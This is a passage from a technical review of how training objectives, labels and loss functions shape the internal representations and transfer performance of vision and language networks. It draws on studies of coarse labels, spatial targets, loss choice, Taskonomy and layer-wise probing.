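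Gjølbye and colleagues could not determine where this knowledge comes from. DINOv3's images come mainly from public Instagram posts, where words may appear next to the things they name or alongside other words. Fan and colleagues' smallest Web-DINO model, with 1 billion parameters, found none of the capitals, although it was also trained on web images full of writing. An encoder that helps a language model read a chart may therefore only need to keep the letters distinct, and the language model can work out what they mean.

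## Same images, different labels or loss functions

Captions give an image model a new target, but they also add information that the photographs lack. Class labels are easier to control. An experimenter can group the same photographs into fewer classes, train the network to predict a measurement instead of a class, or keep the labels and change only the loss function. In each case the images stay the same, and so does the architecture, apart from the number of outputs in the last layer.

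### Turning 1,000 classes into eight

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, varied only the number of classes. They wanted to know how fine the distinctions in training must be before a network's representations resemble those in human and monkey vision. ImageNet comes with 1,000 categories, and they replaced these with 2 to 64 broad classes, which they derived from the photographs in four steps:

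1. They ran all 1.26 million photographs through a finished network, the source, and recorded one vector per photograph. The main sources were CLIP and AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012.
2. They computed the principal components of these vectors. The first component is the direction along which the vectors vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it.
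3. For each component $j$, they found the median position of all the photographs. A photograph $i$ above the median received the digit $b_{ij} = 1$, and any other received 0.
4. They combined the first $n$ digits into a label, which gives $2^n$ classes:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} 2^{\,n-j}\, b_{ij}.$$

Three components give eight classes, numbered 0 to 7. A photograph with the digits 1, 0, 1 belongs to class 5. CLIP's first component separates natural objects from manufactured ones. Its second has big cats at one end and fruit on branches at the other, so the classes don't always match everyday categories.

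Mehta and Bonner then trained AlexNet-style networks from random weights on about a million of the photographs. They used three random seeds for each set of labels and trained matching networks on the original 1,000 categories.

### Brains and human judgements

They used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the networks with three datasets. The first came from brain scans of eight people looking at natural scenes, and the second from electrodes in two macaques' inferotemporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. The third summarised 4.7 million human judgements about which of three pictured objects was the odd one out, covering 1,854 kinds of object. For each network, they chose the best-matching layer on one set of images and reported that layer's score on another.

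Networks trained on as few as eight classes were at least as similar to high-level visual cortex as the 1,000-class networks, in both species. They matched human judgements clearly better. Even networks trained on two CLIP-derived classes matched those judgements better than every 1,000-class network did, and the eight-class network was closer to them for 82% of the objects. Mehta and Bonner found the same pattern in a ResNet-50 and two newer architectures, though with a single training run per condition.

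The eight-class network also came closer to human judgements than much larger released models such as CLIP and DINOv3. This comparison is only suggestive, because the released models also differ in data and training, and Mehta and Bonner did not test whether the gaps in performance were statistically significant.

Not just any coarse labels will do. When Mehta and Bonner applied the same procedure to the raw pixels of shrunken photographs, networks trained on the resulting labels resembled high-level visual cortex less than an untrained network did. The likely reason is that these labels are too easy to compute. Each digit depends only on whether a weighted sum of pixels exceeds a threshold,

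$$b = 1 \ \text{ if } \ w \cdot x > m,$$

so a network can predict it with hardly any processing and has no need to learn what objects look like. The photographs, architecture, loss formula and number of classes were the same as for the CLIP-derived labels, and only the assignment of photographs to classes differed. Few experiments isolate the effect of the target so cleanly.

The coarse networks' advantage probably comes partly from emphasis rather than extra information, because RSA scores depend on which distinctions dominate. People's judgements separate broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles, and training on broad classes also separates them. Mehta and Bonner also fitted weighted sums of each network's activations to the brain scans, which can correct for differences in emphasis. With this method, coarse networks trained on eight classes only approached the 1,000-class level,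 and those trained on 32 matched it.

Coarse training does more than discard fine detail. Mehta and Bonner reduced a 1,000-class network's representation to its first few principal components, which keep its broadest distinctions. With three or more components, the reduced representation matched human judgements less well than a coarsely trained network did. If coarse training had only removed fine detail, the two should have matched them about equally well.

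### Does the source network's knowledge leak into the labels?

One objection is that the new networks may have inherited, through their labels, what CLIP had already learned from captioned images. Each label carries little information, at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits for eight classes, compared with almost 10 for 1,000. But as Mehta and Bonner point out, this limits only the information in each label, not the knowledge used to define the classes. Three bits for each of a million photographs can convey a good deal about how CLIP organises them.

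The results with labels derived from AlexNet weaken the objection. AlexNet was trained on ImageNet's own photographs and categories, without captions or outside images, yet networks trained on its coarse labels still did better than the 1,000-class networks on human judgements.

Two further sets of labels were made without a source network. For the first, Mehta and Bonner sorted the 1,000 categories by whether they were natural or manufactured, small enough to hold in a hand or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A large language model proposed the answers from the category names, and the researchers checked them. Networks trained on the resulting eight classes were as similar to human visual cortex as networks trained on all 1,000, and more similar to human judgements. They scored slightly lower than networks trained on eight classes derived from CLIP.

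The other set came from WordNet, the dictionary of word relations that Qin and colleagues used for their category questions. Mehta and Bonner replaced each category with a broader one above it, which gave between 2 and 57 classes. Networks trained on 10 or more of these classes matched human judgements better than networks trained on 1,000 classes, but only the 57-class network matched visual cortex better. The exact thresholds are uncertain because each condition had only one network, but a small number of sensible classes evidently isn't always enough to improve on 1,000-class training.

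The labels therefore do not have to come from a pretrained model, but they still contain some kind of knowledge. Mehta and Bonner chose the three handmade distinctions because earlier research had linked them to the organisation of visual cortex, and WordNet records how people classify things. Their experiments show that a network can learn human-like representations from very few classes, as long as the images are divided into useful ones.

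### Predicting where an object is

Broad classes still depend on what an object is. In *Vision CNNs Trained to Estimate Spatial Latents Learned Similar Ventral-Stream-Aligned Representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict where an object is instead. They used a 3D graphics engine to draw 1.3 million images, each showing one of 548 digital object models, from 117 categories, in a random position and orientation against a random background. Because the images were computer-generated, the exact distance, position and rotation of every object were available as targets.

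Some networks learned to predict one or more of these spatial quantities, and others learned to predict the object's category or identity. The images and architecture stayed the same, but the loss function changed with the targets. Networks predicting spatial quantities used squared error, and those predicting category or identity used the usual classification loss.

Xie and colleagues scored the networks with Brain-Score, a public set of benchmarks. It fits a linear map from a network's activations to recorded neural responses, then tests the map's predictions on new images. The recordings come from four areas of the ventral stream, the pathway from the primary visual cortex to inferotemporal cortex that researchers usually associate with recognising objects. A separate score measures how closely a network's choices match those of primates in an object-recognition task. The table gives averages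 over five ResNet-50 networks per target.

| Training target | Outputs | Average of four brain areas | Inferotemporal cortex only | Agreement with primates' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 0.399 | 0.472 | 0.107 |
| Position in the picture | 2 | 0.405 | 0.480 | 0.072 |
| Rotation | 6 | 0.403 | 0.460 | 0.171 |
| Category | 117 | 0.412 | 0.501 | 0.440 |
| Particular object | 548 | 0.412 | 0.509 | 0.443 |
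| All of the above | 674 | 0.411 | 0.506 | 0.413 |
| None (untrained) | – | 0.238 | 0.246 | 0.020 |
| ImageNet categories, on photographs | 1,000 | 0.430 | 0.557 | 0.416 |

A network trained to predict only the distance to the object reached 97% of the neural score of a network trained on every target at once.

### From brain similarity back to the task

Xie and colleagues found that networks which perform better at their training task also predict ventral-stream responses better, even when the task isn't object recognition. The correlation between accuracy and neural score was 0.958 among networks trained on categories and 0.975 among networks trained on distance. Earlier studies had found the same relation for object recognition, and researchers often took it to mean that evolution or experience had shaped the ventral stream for recognition. The result for distance undermines that argument,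 because the same reasoning would imply that the ventral stream was shaped to judge distance.

The correlations are weak evidence for either conclusion because they pool networks at different stages of training, and training improves both task performance and the neural score. More generally, a high neural score is evidence for a particular task only if other plausible tasks lead to lower scores.

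The neural scores seem to be close both because the networks learned similar things and because the benchmark misses differences between them. Xie and colleagues compared networks layer by layer with centered kernel alignment (CKA), using the smaller ResNet-18. In the early and middle layers, networks trained on different targets were often at least as similar as networks trained on the same target from different seeds. The networks trained on different targets diverged in the last few layers, and those trained on rotation diverged most.

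For most brain areas, the layer that best predicted the neurons came before the point of divergence, so the neural scores compare the networks mainly where they are alike. The spatial networks did far worse on the score for primates' choices, which uses the next-to-last layer, where the networks differ. But this test is unfair to them because the task is to name categories. Wu, Saha and colleagues found that linear prediction is also more forgiving than RSA.

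The equivalence is weakest in inferotemporal cortex, where category-trained networks score slightly higher in the table. Xie and colleagues also tested five non-public benchmarks for this area, and the spatial networks did significantly worse on two of them and better on one. Similar scores on the public benchmarks therefore can't settle whether distance or position explains the ventral stream as well as recognition does.

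Mehta and Bonner's results point to the same conclusion. If networks trained on eight broad classes are as similar to visual cortex as networks trained on 1,000, the similarity of the 1,000-class networks is not evidence that the brain learns by making such fine distinctions. But Mehta and Bonner's results with pixel labels limit this argument, because a network trained on the wrong task can end up less like the brain than an untrained one.

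### Why different targets produce similar middle layers

Xie and colleagues suspected that the images were partly responsible. Every network was trained on images of objects that varied in distance, position, rotation and category, regardless of which of these it had to predict. A network could ignore the variation it didn't have to predict, or represent it anyway.

The researchers trained some networks to predict distance using images from a single category, and others using images from all 117. They then tested how well a linear classifier could read the category from each layer. The category was easier to read from the middle layers of the networks trained on varied categories, even though none of the networks were trained to predict it. The results were similar for position when the target was distance or rotation.

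Distance estimation may well require some knowledge of shape. Xie and colleagues scaled all the objects so that their longest sides were equal. An object's size in the picture then depends on its distance, its shape and the angle of view, and a network that can tell a bottle from a plate can correct for this. This explanation is less convincing for position, and Xie and colleagues call the link between position and category unexpected.

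Networks trained on categories behaved differently near the output. When objects appeared all over the picture instead of always in the centre, the middle layers contained more information about position, but the last two layers contained less, because the classification objective had reduced it.

### Nine losses for the same labels

Xie and colleagues changed both the targets and the loss formula, but Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) kept the labels fixed and varied the loss in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet's 1,000 categories with nine versions of the loss, tuned the settings for each, and repeated the training eight times per version.

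The baseline was the usual classification loss, also called softmax cross-entropy. Label smoothing changes its targets slightly, by moving a small share $\alpha$ of the probability from the correct class to all $K$ classes:

$$t'_k = (1-\alpha)\,t_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

Sigmoid loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Cosine softmax scores a class by the angle between the image's representation and the class's weights, regardless of their lengths. Squared error pushes the score for every class towards a fixed value. The remaining four keep the usual loss but penalise large scores or large final-layer weights, rescale the scores, or randomly switch off activations (dropout).

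Kornblith and colleagues wanted to know what these changes do to the representation just before the output. They measured class separation, which compares the distances between images of the same class with the distances between images in general:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}.$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the network's representations of two images of the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average for two images of any class. If images of the same class are 0.2 apart on average, and images in general are 0.5 apart, the separation is $1 - 0.2/0.5 = 0.6$. A value of 1 means that, within each class, the representations of all images point in the same direction.

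They then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on their representations for eight other sets of photographs. The table shows the results for three of these sets, followed by the average over all eight after fine-tuning the whole network.

| Loss | ImageNet (%) | Class separation | Food (%) | Car models (%) | Cat and dog breeds (%) | Average after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
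| Usual classification loss | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.427 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 86.3 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
| Rescaled scores | 77.8 | 0.517 | 66.3 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 85.2 |
| Penalty on final weights | 77.7 | 0.572 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 86.4 |
| Penalty on scores | 77.7 | 0.601 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
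| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

Every alternative loss except squared error gave significantly higher ImageNet accuracy than the usual loss. Yet the usual loss gave the best frozen representations for most of the new tasks. Across the nine losses, greater class separation went with lower average accuracy on the new tasks (rank correlation −0.93).

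### Why better classifiers transferred worse

A classifier can ignore differences within a class, and the alternative losses encourage it to. Representing the images in a class more similarly makes the class easier to tell from others, but it also removes details that a new task may need. For example, none of the 196 car models is an ImageNet class, and a network that represents every sports car in nearly the same way has lost much of the information needed to tell the models apart.

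The exception was the cat and dog breeds, where networks with slightly more separation than the baseline did slightly better. This fits the explanation, because 25 of the 37 breeds are themselves ImageNet classes, so pulling each breed together helps. Separation also helped when Kornblith and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network to recognise ImageNet's own classes from 40,000 images. This time the usual loss gave the worst representations. They describe the highly separated networks as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images.

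The nine losses differ in many ways, so the correlation alone can't show that separation is the cause. A second experiment is more convincing because it changes only the temperature $\tau$, the constant that divides the scores in cosine softmax. With a higher $\tau$, the network has to cluster each class more tightly to reach the same loss.

| Temperature $\tau$ | ImageNet (%) | Class separation | Food (%) | Car models (%) |
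|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 73.4 | 62.9 |
| 0.02 | 77.0 | 0.358 | 72.1 | 58.5 |
| 0.04 | 77.6 | 0.562 | 66.0 | 45.1 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 53.7 | 25.7 |

As the temperature increased to 0.04, the network's accuracy rose on ImageNet but fell on the new tasks. Above 0.04, accuracy on the new tasks kept falling and ImageNet accuracy did not improve. The network with the lowest ImageNet accuracy in the table had the best representation for recognising cars.

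Class separation doesn't explain every gain in accuracy. AutoAugment, which alters the training images, raised the baseline's ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7% but left class separation almost unchanged, at 0.353. Kornblith and colleagues note that their networks and dataset were of moderate size. Networks trained with many more classes could discard fewer useful details.

Mehta and Bonner also trained their networks to separate broad groups of images, which could have removed fine distinctions that the 1,000-class networks keep. They did not test transfer to new classification tasks, but they accept that recognising things in detail must require learning more than a handful of broad classes. A change of labels could easily improve a network's similarity to human judgements while reducing its usefulness for new tasks, or the reverse.

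### Do objectives act mainly on late layers?

Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice of loss consistently affected CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, only from about the 13th of ResNet-50's 16 blocks of layers. Earlier blocks were similar whatever the loss. The same pattern appeared in Inception v3, which has a different design. This pattern would explain why fine-tuning removed most of the differences in transfer performance, since fine-tuning changes the late layers a great deal.

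Xie and colleagues found the same pattern with much larger changes to the target. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) compared contrastive training with training on labels, using simple images and the same architecture. The intermediate representations were similar, but the last few layers diverged rapidly as each network fitted its own objective.

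Mehta and Bonner didn't compare their networks with each other layer by layer, so their experiment can't confirm the pattern. They did find that training made little difference to similarity with early visual cortex, and in the macaques' primary visual cortex the untrained network was the best match. But networks trained on pixel labels scored lowest there too, which suggests that a sufficiently different target can affect more than the last few layers.

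High CKA in early layers is also weak evidence on its own, because Davari and colleagues found that the early layers of a trained network can look similar even to those of an untrained one. Xie and colleagues have better evidence, from a separate test, that much of what spatially trained and category-trained networks learned in their early and middle layers was the same. A linear classifier could identify an object's category from those layers about as well in spatially trained networks as in category-trained ones, and usually much better than in untrained networks.

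The clearest exception is *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023), which compared three vision transformers of the same design, all trained on ImageNet without labels. DINO and MoCo-v3 learn by matching altered copies of a photograph, and differed from each other only in the last three of 12 blocks. The third, a masked autoencoder, learns by rebuilding hidden pixels, and differed from the other two much earlier in the network, mainly in its attention and normalisation layers. The first quarter of its layers resembled the first half of theirs.

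The masked autoencoder differs from DINO and MoCo-v3 in its input as well as its loss, because it trains on partly hidden photographs. A fourth network in Shekhar and colleagues' study partly controls for this, since it also trains on partly hidden photographs but learns by matching copies. Its representations were more like those of DINO and MoCo-v3 than those of the autoencoder, so hiding parts of the photograph is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference.

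Networks therefore seem to diverge in earlier layers when their training objectives have less in common. Recognising an object, judging its distance and matching two views of it all benefit from finding the object's outline and parts, so networks trained on these tasks can process images similarly until near the final layers. Reconstructing pixels rewards keeping local detail that the other objectives let a network discard, so the differences can begin earlier. This explanation is plausible but rests on a few comparisons, and none of these studies tested it by directly varying the overlap between two objectives.

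Even a clear difference in late layers may not stop one network from using another's representations. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small trainable layer, and checked whether the combination still worked. The paper did this with a network trained by SimCLR and one trained on labels, both on small photographs. The two were less similar by CKA than two runs from different random starting weights, but in either order the combined network performed as well as if their representations had been the same.

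## Which pretraining tasks help which later tasks

Transfer tests show whether internal differences between networks affect performance on new tasks, but they are only indirect evidence about representations. The scores also depend on which new task is chosen, how many labelled examples it has, and how much of the network the experimenter retrains.

With $\theta_0$ for the pretrained weights and $W$ for the new output weights, linear probing and fine-tuning solve different problems:

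$$\text{probe: } \min_{W} L\big(W h_{\theta_0}(x),\, y\big) \qquad\qquad \text{fine-tuning: } \min_{W,\,\theta} L\big(W h_{\theta}(x),\, y\big)$$

A linear probe measures only what a weighted sum can extract from the representation. The fine-tuned score also depends on how good a starting point the weights are, so the two scores can rank networks differently. Suppose the new task is to decide whether two shapes, each red or blue, have the same colour. Network A represents both colours perfectly but separately. No weighted sum of two colours can reproduce "same or different", so a linear probe gets at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. Network B represents only a guess at the answer, which is right 90% of the time. B therefore scores higher with the probe, but A may well score higher after fine-tuning, because it only has to learn to compare two colours it already represents.

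Such reversals happen in practice. Shekhar and colleagues tested their three vision transformers on recognising ImageNet categories and on drawing boxes around objects in COCO photographs. They scored the box drawing by average precision, which has a maximum of 100.

| Model | ImageNet, linear probe (%) | Object boxes, frozen network | Object boxes, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO (matches altered copies) | 77.8 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
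| MoCo-v3 (matches altered copies) | 76.3 | 28.8 | 48.8 |
| Masked autoencoder (rebuilds hidden patches) | 67.7 | 30.3 | 51.6 |

On the same box-drawing task, DINO came first when its weights were frozen and last when they could change.

### A map of transfer between 26 visual tasks

In *Taskonomy* (2018), Zamir, Sax and colleagues measured transfer between 26 visual tasks, including edge detection, depth estimation and scene classification. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes this as the first large-scale empirical study of its kind. Zamir and colleagues collected 4 million indoor photographs from about 600 buildings and labeled every photograph for every task, so they could change the training target while keeping the images fixed. They computed many of the labels from 3D models of the buildings and took others, such as room type, from existing networks.

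For the main experiments, they trained one network per task on the same 120,000 photographs. Every network had a ResNet-50 encoder followed by an output part suited to its task. They then froze each encoder and, using 16,000 photographs, trained a small two-layer network on its representation to solve a different task. They kept this second network small for the same reason that experimenters keep probes simple.

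The raw losses aren't comparable, since an error in depth and an error in room type have different units. Zamir and colleagues therefore compared the encoders on each test photograph. For a given new task, they calculated how often encoder $i$ gave a better result than encoder $j$, relative to how often it gave a worse one:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\Pr(i \text{ beats } j)}{\Pr(j \text{ beats } i)}.$$

The transfer scores are the entries of the principal eigenvector of this matrix, scaled to add up to 1. With two encoders, if one wins on 80% of the photographs, the ratios are 4 and 1/4, and the scores are 0.8 and 0.2.

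This method ignores the size of a win, so an encoder that is only slightly better on almost every photograph gets nearly the whole score. The scores for each new task also add up to 1 even if none of the encoders helps much with it.

Tasks clustered by what they transferred to, with separate clusters for three-dimensional tasks, two-dimensional tasks, tasks about meaning, and tasks that output a few geometric numbers. Less predictably, Zamir and colleagues found that learning to predict the direction a surface faces was better preparation for estimating depth than the reverse, even though that direction can be calculated from changes in depth.

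The map helped Zamir and colleagues choose which tasks to train in full. By transferring from those tasks to the rest, they could solve ten tasks with about a third of the labels and nearly the same performance as training each one separately. Encoders chosen from the map also beat standard ImageNet features on new tasks.

Some low scores may reflect poor training instead of a poor match between tasks. The network for one camera-position task beat a readout from a random network on only 62% of photographs, so it had probably learned little that could transfer. The map was based on indoor photographs and frozen encoders, but its rankings agreed well with the results when Zamir and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet (rank correlation 0.82) and on Places, a set of scene photographs (0.86). Frozen and fine-tuned rankings can therefore agree, though they diverged for Shekhar and colleagues'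 three models.

*Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) found that comparing networks' representations gives a meaningful indication of how well they transfer, without training thousands of extra networks. But a similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't show when one task helps another more than the reverse, as with depth and surface direction.

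### Extra training tasks for language models

Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018), in *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, ran a similar comparison for language. They trained a two-layer recurrent network on one task at a time, froze it, and trained new models on top of it for the nine tasks in GLUE. They also tested the tasks as an intermediate training step for two pretrained language models, BERT and ELMo, which uses recurrent networks to read text in both directions. They kept almost all of ELMo's weights frozen but updated all of BERT's during both the intermediate and final tasks.

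The table gives average GLUE scores for some of the tasks.

| Extra training task | New network | Added to ELMo | Added to BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| Predicting words | 70.4 | – | – |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 69.1 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 67.7 | 71.6 | 79.4 |
| Translating English into German | 68.1 | 72.1 | 73.9 |
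| Writing the next sentence | 68.7 | 71.7 | 75.2 |
| Replying to Reddit comments | 66.9 | 71.0 | 75.6 |

Pretraining on most tasks gave barely better results than leaving the network's weights random. This baseline was strong because the models trained on top could bypass the recurrent network and use word representations from ELMo, which had already been trained on text. Repeating the baseline with five seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.4, so differences of half a point mean little. Random networks can also be strong baselines on other kinds of data. In *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026), a frozen random network scored 93.0% on recordings of Japanese vowels, against 93.5% for one trained on next-step prediction, but on recordings of hand gestures it scored only 36.6%, against 57.6% for the trained network.

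Predicting words gave the best average score of any single pretraining task across nine later tasks, but 1.5 points of its 2.2-point lead came from CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. It raised the CoLA score from 16.9 to 30.7. On rating sentence similarity, word prediction scored slightly lower than the random network.

The tasks generally differed in their data as well as their targets, with datasets ranging from a few hundred examples to 30 million sentences. Wang and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison with two networks trained on the same Wikipedia text. One learned to predict words and averaged 70.1, while the other learned to write the next sentence and averaged 68.7. The gap came entirely from CoLA, and the next-sentence network averaged slightly higher on the other tasks. The target clearly affected what transferred, but calling either network better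 in general would be misleading. Across all the newly trained networks, scores on CoLA and on sentence similarity had a correlation of −0.60.

### When an extra task does harm

Adding translation training raised ELMo's average score by 1.6 points but lowered BERT's by 4.9. Wang and colleagues suspect that BERT forgot some of its earlier training, since translation differs greatly from predicting hidden words. ELMo's weights were frozen, so it could not forget in this way. Forgetting would also explain why BERT's results got worse with more data for tasks such as translation.

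Translation training hurt BERT most on tasks with few labelled examples. Accuracy on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 69.7% to 54.9%, and the CoLA score fell from 56.6 to 47.0. On two tasks with 67,000 and 364,000 examples, accuracy fell by less than half a point. Fine-tuning can apparently repair most of the damage when there is enough labelled data, so equal scores after fine-tuning don't show that two networks started with equally useful representations.

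Helpful effects could be just as narrow. Training BERT on MNLI raised accuracy on RTE, a nearly identical task, by 7.2 points. Averaged over nine tasks, that gain equals the whole rise in the average score. Wang and colleagues argue that intermediate tasks do more than add training time, because training on only 7,000 examples of rating sentence similarity helped, while some much larger tasks hurt performance. But the benefit from the similarity task was 0.6 points in a single run, and BERT's standard deviation across seeds was 0.5 points.

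### Matching views against rebuilding patches

Shekhar and colleagues' comparison helps explain why an objective can do poorly on one transfer test and well on another. The masked autoencoder scored about 10 points below DINO on a linear probe, partly because the two networks store information about the object's category in different places. DINO and MoCo-v3 apply their losses to the transformer's summary token, so training gathers category information there by the last layer. The autoencoder's loss applies to the rebuilt patches, not to the summary token. When Shekhar and colleagues averaged the other tokens instead of using the summary token, the models' last layers differed less in category information.

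They also gave the probe summary tokens from other layers.

| Model | Last layer only (%) | Last layer and best earlier one (%) | All layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.2 |
| MoCo-v3 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Masked autoencoder | 67.7 | 69.5 | 70.1 |

Adding earlier layers to the probe's input helped only the autoencoder by more than a fraction of a point. Adding a second copy of the last layer didn't help in the same way, so the extra inputs alone can't explain the gain. A three-layer nonlinear probe on the last layer also helped the autoencoder, by 1.3 points, but did almost nothing for the other two. The standard probe therefore missed some of the category information in the autoencoder. Even with the best of these readouts, though, the autoencoder was still 6 to 8 points behind, which is much of the original gap.

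The networks also differ in what they discard. Shekhar and colleagues trained an image generator to draw pictures from each network's representation. The generated object always faced the same way as the original when the representation came from the autoencoder, but it could face either left or right when the representation came from DINO or MoCo-v3. DINO and MoCo-v3 were trained to match photographs with mirrored copies, which rewards discarding direction. An autoencoder has to keep direction to reconstruct the pixels in the right places.

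Keeping track of position helps a model draw boxes around objects. With frozen weights, the autoencoder scored 18.7 on small objects, against 15.5 for MoCo-v3, and the two did about equally well on large ones. DINO's higher overall score seems to depend on its use of both small and large crops, since a version without the small crops scored 30.0, just below the autoencoder. Removing the small crops changes which images must match, and this changed the ranking of the two kinds of objective.

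Similar objectives led to similar representations even in different architectures. Transformers and convolutional networks that both learned by matching copies of an image were more alike than two transformers with different kinds of objective. Autoencoders with different architectures were also more alike than those two transformers, but only when comparing layers at different depths. The comparison is also imperfectly matched, because the autoencoder trained for 800 passes over ImageNet and the others for 300, with different image alterations.

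### What fine-tuning does to the difference

Fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels made the autoencoder much more like MoCo-v3. The attention and normalisation layers, which had differed most, became the most similar, though some later layers became less similar. Category information moved into the last layer's summary token, and adding earlier layers to the probe no longer helped. The fine-tuned autoencoder also represented an object and its mirror image in much the same way.

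Fine-tuning can make networks less alike. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) compares a masked autoencoder with a JEPA model, which predicts the representation of a hidden region instead of its pixels. The two networks became less similar after fine-tuning to detect Alzheimer's disease. Brain-scan collections are far smaller than ImageNet, so there may be too few labels to push both networks towards the same solution.

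Further training can reduce the effect of the pretraining objective on performance. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) connected image encoders with different pretraining objectives to a language model and kept training them. In the main comparison, the image-only encoder WebSSL and an encoder with no pretraining had the highest average scores on questions about images, and the other encoders were 0.7 to 1.8 points behind. No objective was best for every kind of question. The encoder with no pretraining was better than all the pretrained ones at reading text and charts.

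The initial objective is likely to matter more when labels are scarce. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026) used frozen encoders with the same architecture to grade the clarity of green gemstones from very few examples. Encoders trained with labels or a contrastive objective did better with linear probes, while information in the masked autoencoder was easier to recover with nonlinear probes. Results on ImageNet follow a similar pattern.

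### Useful features before the last layer

Testing only the last layer can also miss what a network trained by contrast has learned. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), Bolya, Huang and colleagues trained a 50-layer image encoder to match photographs, and later videos, to captions. They then froze it and tested its layers on several tasks. Layer 47 was best for answering questions about images, layers around 40 were best for locating objects and estimating depth, and layer 32 was best for tracking objects through a video. With the best layer for each task, the encoder roughly matched AIMv2 (which learns by generating captions) on language tasks and DINOv2 on spatial tasks.

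AIMv2 and DINOv2 also performed best at layers before the last on tasks unlike their pretraining. In all three models, performance tended to drop less towards the last layer when the new task resembled the pretraining task. Comparing only the last layers would therefore exaggerate how specialised the models are. The models also differ in size and data, so these results don't isolate the effect of the objective.

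Bolya and colleagues had an explanation for the peak in tracking. Up to layer 32, each patch mostly used information from nearby patches. From layer 33, a few background patches began to accumulate information about the whole image, and all the other patches used it. That global information helps identify the image's contents, but tracking was tested by finding the most similar patch in the next frame, with no trained readout to separate local information from global.

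The choice of layer also mattered when Bolya and colleagues connected different layers of the encoder to a language model and trained the encoder further.

| Layer connected | Reading text and charts | Questions about images | Writing captions | Questions about videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 75.4 | 112.8 | 53.9 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 76.6 | 115.7 | 54.1 |
| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 76.5 | 116.7 | 53.7 |

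Using layer 47 instead of the last layer raised the reading score by 9.3 points and slightly lowered the captioning score. The last three layers had either discarded some of the information needed for reading or made it harder to extract, since each layer is computed from the one before it and can't add information about the image. After longer training with the language model, the last layer became the best for every group of language tasks.

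These useful middle layers depend on the training recipe as well as the contrastive loss. Bolya and colleagues started from a standard CLIP recipe and changed it step by step, using the same 2.3 billion captioned images and about the same amount of computation. The changes included moving from small images to larger ones during training and altering the photographs more strongly. Together, the changes raised the best layer's score for locating objects by almost 10 points, although the last layer stopped improving after the change in image size. Larger batches and a different optimiser helped the network fit the contrastive loss but didn't improve its best layer for locating objects. One of the later changes added a second loss, which matches hidden patches with their visible versions, so the objective didn't stay entirely fixed.

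### Experiments that inspect only the output layer

An objective most directly influences the last layer, so researchers who compare networks only there can mistake a difference in the final processing for a difference throughout the network. For example, Kornblith and colleagues measured class separation and worse transfer just before the output, but the earlier layers of their networks were similar whatever the loss.

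Comparing only last layers can also mislead readers about how objectives respond to scale. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, CLIP hardly improved with size. Bolya and colleagues found that the last layer of their own encoder also stopped improving, while its best layer kept improving. With the standard CLIP recipe, however, even the best layer levelled off, so testing earlier layers might not have changed Fan and colleagues' result.

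Researchers disagree about whether the training objective determines which layer works best. Skean and colleagues (2025) found that middle layers beat the last one in language models. Among vision transformers, they found this only in a model that predicts image patches in sequence, and concluded that sequential prediction was responsible. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) argues against this, using a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The more the new images differed from the pretraining images, the worse the model's last layers did compared with earlier ones. In a follow-up, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), fine-tuning removed this pattern, and accuracy rose all the way to the last layer.

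The objective probably still has some influence. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) uses a method that selects several layers for each task, and the selection varied with how the network was trained. For labelling regions of an image, the method selected layers 0, 9 and 11 in DINOv2, and layers 0, 3 and 11 in BEiT, which learns by predicting hidden patches. Using the selected layers raised BEiT's score on street scenes by 3.1 points.

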